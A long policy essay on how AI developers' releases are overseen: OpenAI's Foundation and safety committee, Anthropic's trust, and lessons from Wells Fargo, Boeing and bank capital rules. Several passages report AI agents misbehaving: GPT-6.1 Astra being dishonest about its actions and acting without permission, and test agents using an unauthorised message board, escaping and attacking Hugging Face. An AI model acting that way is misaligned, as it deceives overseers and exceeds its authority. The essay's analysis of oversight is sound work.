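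By late November, Anthropic had given METR broad access, and OpenAI had signed agreements for shorter, more limited projects. Even if Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look for one.

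Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. SB 53's new whistleblower protections might not help in such a case, because the law does not list private evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. California could add licensed auditors and embedded evaluators to that list without changing anything else in the law.

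## Boards, trusts and attorneys general

A company's board of directors can stop a release, which an embedded evaluator cannot do even after finding a danger, because the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, so the directors have little reason to hold back a profitable product. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given someone other than their investors the power to choose directors.

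OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, which governs both, members of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting that purpose. Stockholders can, but if the company is unlisted, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of its shares. If a charity neglects its purpose, the state's attorney general can sue on behalf of the people it is meant to serve. Because OpenAI has a charity at the top of its structure, attorneys general have a legal power over it that they lack over Anthropic, which has no such charity.

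### The charity that controls OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. When it later proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, investigated. In October 2025 they accepted a revised plan to reorganise the company's ownership. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

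The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Jennings obtained before she agreed not to object. Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed.

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N. While it holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the word "sole" in both documents applies only to appointments, so stockholders may be able to remove them too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create other shares that can vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

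Bonta's office must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a significant weakening of its shares. The notice period starts only when the office has all the material facts. The memorandum doesn't let Bonta veto the change, but he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and has time to go to court. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent.

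The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The memorandum applies this rule to every decision of the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of Foundation directors. The committee might therefore bring a disputed release under the rule by taking it up. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

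The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's. If the Foundation's directors replaced the company's board, most of them would be removing themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

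Both attorneys general asked that, within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who also joins the committee and can observe the company's board without voting. His appointment fits Delaware's wording. California's version asks for a "current" director, which literally means someone already on the board in October 2025, though Bonta would gain little by insisting on that.

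Christiano remains a senior adviser at CAISI, the government's testing body. He will stay away from CAISI's work on OpenAI and from all of its model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise to the Foundation.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 with Altman, the chief executive, as a member. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September it became an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. The Decoder lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, so Altman was no longer a member.

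The 2025 agreements keep the committee inside the Foundation. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The chief executive's decision is therefore less final than the company's pre-restructuring safety plan suggests. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. That phrase implies that a release has to wait if the committee does not respond, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

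Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee is concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. Its remit would include both a chatbot that harms users' mental health and a model that helps someone build a weapon.

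The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that in many other cases the committee asked for more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available answer to Weissman's complaint, although his published remarks don't specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

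It has few resources for the job. Its members work part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation.

The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this provision now to request engineers, but they would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would also need some staff of its own.

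### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

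GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια*. The new model was more often dishonest about its own actions, carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. OpenAI announced that it was cancelling the release the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time because it usually presents new products there. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

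No public evidence shows whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in this decision or in the summer's training pauses. OpenAI's published accounts of the two-week pause, the longer hold on its largest training run and the release of GPT-6 Astra do not mention the committee. The only role OpenAI has described for it in these events is overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face breach (Fortune (2026)). The two formal delays that Kolter described came before these events.

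Management may have acted on its own, at the committee's request, or because it expected the committee to object. The pauses may also be explained by OpenAI's safety plan, which, as Fortune (2026) notes, had already committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold. If management acted alone, these decisions are evidence of its caution but not of whether the committee could restrain a less careful management.

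The agreements require OpenAI to report publicly each year on its progress towards its mission, but not to publish the committee's decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in that report when the committee halted or delayed a model.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could choose one of five directors. That number was to grow over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board in 2025.

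The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither management nor investors can pack the trust by ordinary appointment. By January 2026 they included Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Few people have both the knowledge and the independence for such work. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and joined OpenAI's committee two years later.

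The trust has less direct power over a release than the OpenAI committee, because the trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. They would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace the directors they had elected and hope the new ones acted in time. Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the trust on changes to the company's safety policy, but the trustees had no veto when, in February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause.

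A supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. In 2023 Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental structure, but did not give the percentages. A failsafe is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors might otherwise become incompetent or eccentric with nobody able to remove them.

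But the same provision could be used against trustees who were doing their job. If it required an 85 per cent supermajority, for example, holders of just over 15 per cent of the votes could protect the trust against everyone else. The trust's security therefore depends on whether founders, employees or investors who support it hold enough votes to block a change.

The trust is also harder for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue to make the trustees follow the trust's terms. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the ones with OpenAI, so if the trustees and stockholders both accepted a dangerous release, nobody else could use the trust to challenge it.

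### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. They had the legal right to remove him because the non-profit controlled the business and investors had no vote.

Investors and staff had other ways to resist. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares in a forthcoming deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk.

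Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The new board included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who shared Altman's belief that AI would bring large benefits (Fortune (2023)).

No court had overruled the directors, and they could have refused to reinstate Altman. But they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while its researchers continued the same work at Microsoft. A safety-minded board would have lost whatever influence it had over that work.

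The directors also weakened their position by not preparing investors or staff and by offering no specific evidence that might have persuaded employees to support them. Nobody knows whether a better explanation would have been enough.

The episode is also an imperfect test of a power to halt a release, because dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the whole company, whereas delaying one model usually costs it some weeks of sales. Kolter's account of two delays without pushback suggests that directors can use the narrower power more easily. An attempt by the committee to block a flagship model for a year would be a harder test.

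The dismissal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The board's brief use of its power therefore helped prompt OpenAI to try to take that power away, and the attorneys general prevented OpenAI from removing all of it.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014. Its founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. One idea was to adopt a legal structure used by non-profits. The talks failed in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May.

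DeepMind's leaders had the opposite problem to OpenAI's board. They had the loyalty of their researchers and knew more about the technology than almost anyone at Google, but they had no legal power to insist on autonomy. They also needed Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and most of its income came from work for other parts of Google's parent company. If the researchers had left together, they would have needed another owner rich enough to pay for their computers.

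Google had little reason to agree, since it would have kept paying for DeepMind while giving up control of the results. It instead integrated DeepMind more closely, and in 2023 merged it with Google's other main AI research group. The founders would have had more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it.

This is a reason to write a safety body's powers into the company's structure before the largest investors arrive, as Anthropic tried to do. But the company will still need money afterwards. As part of its recapitalisation, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft cannot use that contract to order the release of a model, but a company with bills of that size needs new products to sell. Although the committee can ignore stockholders' profits when it considers a delay, it would find it hard to ignore the possibility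 that the company will run out of money and lose its influence over AI altogether.

### Lawsuits and stock-market listings

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised in October 2025 to keep fighting the restructuring and argued that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". The Foundation still held its Class N shares a year later. Kolter's testimony is probably the most useful thing outsiders have learned from the trial so far, because there is hardly any other public evidence that the committee had delayed a model.

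The memorandum did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI under other laws over the Hugging Face attack, because both sides kept their rights in other disputes. If he had sued under the memorandum, he might have had to prove that directors put money ahead of the mission in a safety decision, and most of the evidence would have been in private discussions and board papers. If he wins court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing, they will limit the company more specifically than the memorandum does.

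Stock-market listings could change these arrangements further. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Anthropic is also preparing for a listing. A listing would require both companies to tell investors far more about how the Class N and Class T shares work, probably including the supermajority that can amend Anthropic's trust. It would not by itself take those shares from their holders.

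It would also make it easier for stockholders to sue over neglect of the public purpose. Before a listing, investors in Anthropic would need 2 per cent of the company. At its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that is

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion.

For a listed company, Delaware law lowers the shareholding needed to bring this kind of case to $2 million if that is less than 2 per cent of the shares. If a developer listed its shares, a modest pension fund could bring a case that only a few giant investors can bring today. The fund would still struggle to win, because judges usually defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal interest in the decision.

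Stockholders who care only about money could also sue, for example if delaying a model lowers the share price. OpenAI's directors would have a good defence if the delay really concerned safety, because the company's charter forbids them to consider stockholders' profits in such decisions. Anthropic's directors must balance profit and purpose, so their defence would depend more on how they weighed the two.

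Ordinary market pressure may be the greater danger. A public company's share price shows every day how investors view a delay, and employees paid in shares can see how much caution is costing them. In November 2023, a single planned share sale helped turn OpenAI's staff against the board.

### The case for relying on insiders

Supporters of internal oversight can reply that an informed insider acts faster than any regulator, and OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is good evidence for this. Axios reported at the time that the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements when it could not yet "rule out" critical hacking ability. A government would usually need firmer evidence to order such a pause, and OpenAI did not have to give anyone notice or a hearing.

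Some decisions also have to be made faster than any agency could act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

But speed helps only if the insider knows about the danger. An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's technical report, says that on 27 June staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company resumed testing in early July after repairing a server that the agents had crashed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The managers who led the repair did not know about the message board.

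Nobody has said whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of any of this. A power to halt releases would have been little use, because OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model that was mainly responsible. The committee also oversees development, so it could have asked for safer tests if someone had told it about the earlier escapes.

The insider must also be willing to act. Suppose a faulty model does one unit of harm a day and would run for 100 days if nobody intervened. Insiders stop it after one day if they know about the fault and are willing to act, which has probability *p*. A regulator always stops it after 30 days. These figures are invented. Relying on insiders alone means an expected harm of

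*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 100,

which is less than the regulator's 30 only if *p* is above about 71 per cent. With *p* at 50 per cent, insiders alone allow 50.5 units of harm. If the regulator acts whenever the insiders don't, the figure falls to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 15.5.

The insider is still valuable when *p* is 50 per cent, because it saves 29 days half the time. But outsiders cannot estimate *p* if the committee's decisions are private. Bonta and Jennings could ask OpenAI to tell them each time the committee delays a model or learns of an escape. OpenAI could share this information at the quarterly meetings between Bonta's office and senior company staff that the memorandum already provides for.

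## Staged transfers of authority in banking and aviation

When insiders fail to deal with a danger, a regulator can take over some of a company's decisions and leave the rest to its managers. American bank and aviation regulators have done this for decades, and have also had to decide when to hand the power back. The return worked very differently under the Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo, in the Federal Aviation Administration's dealings with Boeing, and under a 1991 law on weak banks.

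### A limit on one bank's size

Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The scandal broke in 2016. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank and a supervisor of its large banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. That was $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors in 2018.

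The Federal Reserve chose to limit Wells Fargo's size because it blamed the bank's pursuit of growth for the abuses. Its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) describes a strategy that put growth first without controls to match. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, so the limit didn't punish its customers. Size was also easy to check, because large banks already report their assets to the Fed every quarter.

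The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applies the cap to the average of two consecutive quarters. If Wells Fargo's assets averaged $1.97 trillion in one quarter, they could average at most $1.93 trillion in the next. This gave the bank some room to absorb a sudden inflow of deposits.

Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by only $300 million to $400 million, less than 2 per cent of its 2017 profit. But its competitors kept growing. JPMorgan Chase went from about $2.5 trillion in assets at the end of 2017 to more than $4 trillion in 2025, so the pressure on Wells Fargo to satisfy the Fed increased every year without any new order.

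### Why the cap lasted seven years

For the cap to be lifted, the order required Wells Fargo to submit two plans within 60 days, one to improve its board's oversight and one to improve its risk management. The Fed had to accept both plans. The bank then had to carry them out and have an outside expert review the results by 30 September 2018. The Fed also had to confirm in writing that the bank had met every condition.

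On that timetable, the cap could have ended within a year. Bloomberg News' *Wells Fargo's growth ban won't end until vote of full Fed board* quotes the bank's chief executive, Tim Sloan, as planning to operate under it only "through the first part of 2019". The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than six years after Sloan resigned.

The order set deadlines for the bank, which the Fed could extend. The Fed had no deadline for its own decision, and the cap stayed in place until it made one. The conditions were public but left a lot to judgement. A plan had to be "acceptable", and the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, wrote in December 2018 that the bank had to carry out its remedies "to our satisfaction" (Rucker and Moise, 2018, *Wells Fargo won't be allowed to grow unless problems fixed*).

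The decision also became more political. Powell had intended to leave it to staff, but Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him for a public vote by the Fed's governors, and he agreed in May 2018 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *After Push from Senator Warren, Federal Reserve Will Require Public Board Vote*, 2018). One governor had recused himself because of family ties to the bank, leaving only Powell and Lael Brainard to decide at the time. A public vote makes it harder to lift a limit quietly as a favour, but it also gives governors a reason to wait, because anyone who votes to release the bank too early will share the blame for its next scandal.

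Wells Fargo submitted its outside review in September 2024, six years after the original deadline, according to a report relayed by Banking Dive. That same month, another bank regulator cited weaknesses in Wells Fargo's controls against money laundering. The Fed's announcements don't show how much of the delay came from slow repairs and how much from the Fed's own caution.

The Fed had to approve the reviewer and the scope of the review that was supposed to clear Wells Fargo, and the Federal Reserve (2025) reports that it also completed its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management. Warren objected that the bank had "purchased for itself" the review, which would be a decisive objection if the Fed had relied on the review alone.

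The rest of the order stayed in force after the cap ended. Wells Fargo still had to show, in a second outside review, that its improvements worked and would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole action on 5 March 2026, so for nine months the bank could grow under an order that the Fed could still tighten. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited the repair to good management, a strong board and strict supervision, and warned that "all three will need to continue", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

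The Fed had also adjusted the cap once, in April 2020, when it temporarily stopped counting certain pandemic loans to small businesses. The cap was meant to discipline the bank, but it had begun to obstruct emergency lending.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to do all its certification work, so it delegates some to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees can inspect a finished aircraft and issue its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. They represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and cannot deliver an aircraft without the certificate.

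The FAA took this task back for the 737 MAX on 26 November 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and for the 787 on 15 February 2022, after repeated production defects. Boeing's unit kept its other delegated work.

Boeing nearly got the task back too soon. In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw the company drafted a request to return it. They had carried out more than 900 inspections, and the official who wrote the request saw a steady improvement in quality. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's watchdog, examined the same data and found the opposite. The average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023. Over those 31 months, that comes to

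31 × 0.091 ≈ 2.8

more problems per aircraft. For the 787, the FAA had only three inspections to go on.

The officials also didn't know that colleagues were investigating complaints of pressure on Boeing's inspectors. Boeing had reported 34 such complaints, and the FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. When the auditors asked for the criteria for returning authority, the FAA said it had criteria but could not produce them.

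On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the accident stopped the request. The plane had left the factory without bolts that should have held the panel in place. Final inspections by the FAA's own staff had not prevented this, so taking over the last check did not fix problems earlier on the production line.

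### A production cap and alternating weeks

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same model the next day. Airlines could return each aircraft to service once it passed the required inspection, so they did not have to wait for Boeing to reform its factories. The FAA changed the terms as it learned more. It approved an inspection method on 8 January, but a day later Boeing was revising its instructions, and the FAA then wanted data from 40 inspections before it approved a final version.

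The FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production. Its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that the agency "halted production expansion" but gives no number. Press reports put the limit at 38 aircraft a month. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* explains that the FAA wanted Boeing to value safety and quality over speed. Boeing's output was below 38 for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so for a long time the cap served mainly as a warning.

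Boeing had to qualify for each increase. The limit rose to 42 planes a month in October 2025, and in May 2026 the company passed a final "capstone review" for 47, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Boeing's chief executive expects further increases of five, about six months apart.

On 29 September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Auditors had recorded that the FAA managers who wanted to restore Boeing's authority believed the company had dealt with the pressure on its inspectors, but could not check this until those inspectors were doing the job again. Alternating weeks solved this problem by letting the FAA compare its own inspectors with Boeing's on aircraft from the same factories. If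 Boeing's inspectors were under pressure from managers, they would probably record fewer defects than the FAA's.

The FAA (2026) reports that after eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. It gave Boeing back the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, more than six and a half years after first taking them away.

This is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, but it has gaps. The announcement doesn't give the number of defects found in the FAA's weeks or Boeing's. Boeing's inspectors knew they were being evaluated, and a company could also schedule its more troublesome aircraft for the regulator's weeks if it knew the rotation in advance. The FAA had promised the auditors that it would set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025. It began the partial return the day before that deadline, and neither announcement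 lists the criteria.

Keeping the certificates also left FAA inspectors less time to watch mechanics build aircraft, because they had to sign off the finished ones. The agency plans to use the time it has saved on earlier stages of production, and the missing bolts are a good reason to do so.

### Automatic action against weak banks

Officials decided when to step in at Wells Fargo and Boeing, but Congress has limited that choice for failing banks. During the 1980s, regulators often let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many lost still more money. In 1991, Congress responded by creating prompt corrective action, which ties restrictions to a bank's capital.

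Capital is roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund. Regulators measure capital in several ways and compare each amount with the bank's assets. Common equity is the narrowest of the first three measures below, and total capital also includes some long-term debt. The first three ratios count risky assets more heavily than safe ones, while the leverage ratio counts all assets equally.

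| Tier | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
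| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

A bank that fails any one measure drops to a lower tier. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It cannot pay dividends, may grow only under an accepted plan, and needs permission to open branches or enter new businesses. If it becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take further action, such as making it sell shares or replace directors, and senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises.

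For a bank in the lowest tier, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, who takes control from the bank's managers. The regulator can choose another course if the deposit insurer agrees, but must justify it again every 90 days. After roughly nine months, only a bank that meets strict conditions can avoid a receiver.

Moving back up is mostly automatic too, because a bank leaves the tier once it restores its ratios. A parent company's guarantee of the recovery plan lasts longer, until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

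A bank can fall through all the tiers quickly. Take one with $100 billion in assets and $5 billion in capital, all of it tangible equity. It is just well capitalised by its leverage ratio. If it writes off $3.2 billion in bad loans, its ratio becomes

1.8 / 96.8 ≈ 1.9 per cent,

and it is critically undercapitalised. If its managers put off the write-off, it will still appear well capitalised.

The Government Accountability Office found evidence of this problem after the financial crisis. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), it reported that since 2008, every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. The losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that had never gone through it. Capital often falls only after loans have gone bad and earnings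 have dropped, so the restrictions came too late. The office asked regulators to consider earlier triggers based on other signs of trouble.

Silicon Valley Bank showed the same weakness in 2023. At the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion in equity, but about $15 billion in bond losses that accounting rules let it leave out of its capital. It still counted as well capitalised when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

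### What the design choices change

A number can define either the trigger for a restriction or the limit it sets. Prompt corrective action has a numerical trigger, so a regulator who wants to wait has to explain why. The Fed used its judgement in deciding to impose the Wells Fargo cap, but expressed the cap as a number. Anyone could check whether the bank was obeying it, even though the problem, bad governance, has no unit of measurement.

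A cap on one quantity does not stop a company from managing everything else badly. Wells Fargo could have made riskier loans without growing, and Boeing could have built 38 poor aircraft a month. The caps mainly put pressure on the companies to fix their problems, so the regulators also had to demand plans and check the results. A cap puts the most pressure on a company that strongly wants more of the capped quantity and cannot easily find a substitute.

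Automatic rules protect against officials who hesitate, but they fail if the measure that triggers them lags behind the danger. Discretion lets officials act on early signs but lets them put off awkward decisions. The 1991 law partly combines the two. Regulators can treat an unsafe bank as if it were one tier lower, but they cannot move a bank up a tier if its capital ratios are too low. For AI, a similar rule would let officials act before a model crossed a threshold but require them to act once it had.

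Published conditions help even when they are vague. Wells Fargo knew which plans and reviews the Fed wanted, and Warren could criticise the evidence. Nobody could do that for the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, because the criteria for lifting them were unpublished. The FAA had no written criteria in 2023, and its officials read worsening data as progress.

### What could replace the capital ratio

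AI developers' nearest equivalents to capital ratios are capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A capital ratio compares a bank's protection with its exposure, but a capability threshold measures only the exposure, so a useful AI version would also have to test the safeguards. In the following ladder, an invented example, an outside tester measures both the model's hacking ability and the safeguards.

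| Test result | What follows automatically | How the developer regains control |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | The developer decides on release | Not needed |
| High, safeguards pass | Release, with a new test every three months | Not needed |
| High, safeguards fail | No new customers for the hacking functions | It passes a repeat test |
| Critical, safeguards pass | Vetted customers only | Each group opens after a period without a serious bypass |
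| Critical, safeguards fail | Suspension within three days, including internal use, unless the regulator publishes reasons to wait | Isolated testing first, then staff, then vetted customers |

Capability tests could work better than the banking rules in one respect, because they can find a dangerous capability before anyone has used it, whereas a bank's capital falls after its losses have begun. The regulator would have to make the tests compulsory and run them on a schedule, just as banks must file their accounts every quarter.

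The freeze on new customers resembles the Wells Fargo cap. Existing users would keep their service, and the freeze would hurt the developer more as its competitors expanded. But the developer could give the same customers a more capable model, which would raise the risk without violating the freeze. The regulator would therefore also have to freeze the model, with an exception for security repairs.

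"Pass" is the hardest word in the table to define. One possible measure is how many hours skilled testers need to get past the safeguards. But the result depends heavily on who is testing and what counts as a bypass, as the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. Bank regulators also argue about what counts as capital, but they work from standard accounts.

### Where the comparison fails

AI models change much faster than banks or aircraft. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with the more capable GPT-6 Astra in less than two months. A regulator that took the 90 days allowed for a failing bank might decide after the developer had replaced the model. The regulator could extend restrictions to successor models, as the FRONTIER Act would, or judge the developer's process for approving releases, much as the FAA judged Boeing's inspectors over many aircraft.

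Once several models complete every challenge in a test of AI capability, the test also can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. A regulator can write harder challenges, but then has to decide what score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. Measuring testers' hours avoids a fixed maximum, but the hours won't be comparable over time as testers get better tools.

AI regulators also have little history to learn from. More than 1,600 American banks failed or needed government help between 1980 and 1994, and even with that experience, Congress and the bank regulators set triggers that proved too late. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so any threshold for AI is partly a guess.

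The shortage of cases would also make it hard to copy the FAA's alternating weeks. Suppose a developer approves some releases itself, and a regulator wants to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in ten has a serious fault. If the true rate were one in ten, the chance of seeing no serious faults would fall below 5 per cent only after 29 releases (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A manufacturer that builds 42 aircraft a month and certifies half of them itself would reach 29 in about six weeks. A developer that approves six major releases a year would need almost five years, and the company would have changed substantially by then.

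Smaller decisions come up more often than model releases. For example, Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the company's least restricted cyber tier. They could instead assign each application at random to one or the other, have an outside reviewer recheck a sample from both groups, and compare the mistakes. Random assignment would prevent the company from steering difficult applicants towards the government. If Anthropic's decisions proved sound, the government could return these reviews to the company first, and keep its say over the release of new models until it had better evidence about those decisions.

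## Legal checks on the government's own power

The Federal Reserve and the FAA took over decisions at Wells Fargo and Boeing under statutes that Congress had written for banks and aircraft. American officials have restricted AI releases without a statute written for AI, and critics on the left and the right worry about the consequences. An official who can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company the president dislikes, influence what a model says, or help a competitor.

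### Fears of abuse

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June suspension of Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objects that one administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and approves releases, all in secret. Officials could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while a competitor backed by the president's family released its own, or secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. These cases are hypothetical, but secrecy would make real ones hard to detect.

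The libertarian Cato Institute is more concerned that officials can act without a specific statute, published reasons or any threshold. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, warned that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Michael, who is also a senior Pentagon official, celebrated the September ruling against Anthropic by writing that "the hammer of justice has smashed" its arguments. Cato goes too far when it claims that a company cannot turn to the courts, since Anthropic has already won one case against the government.

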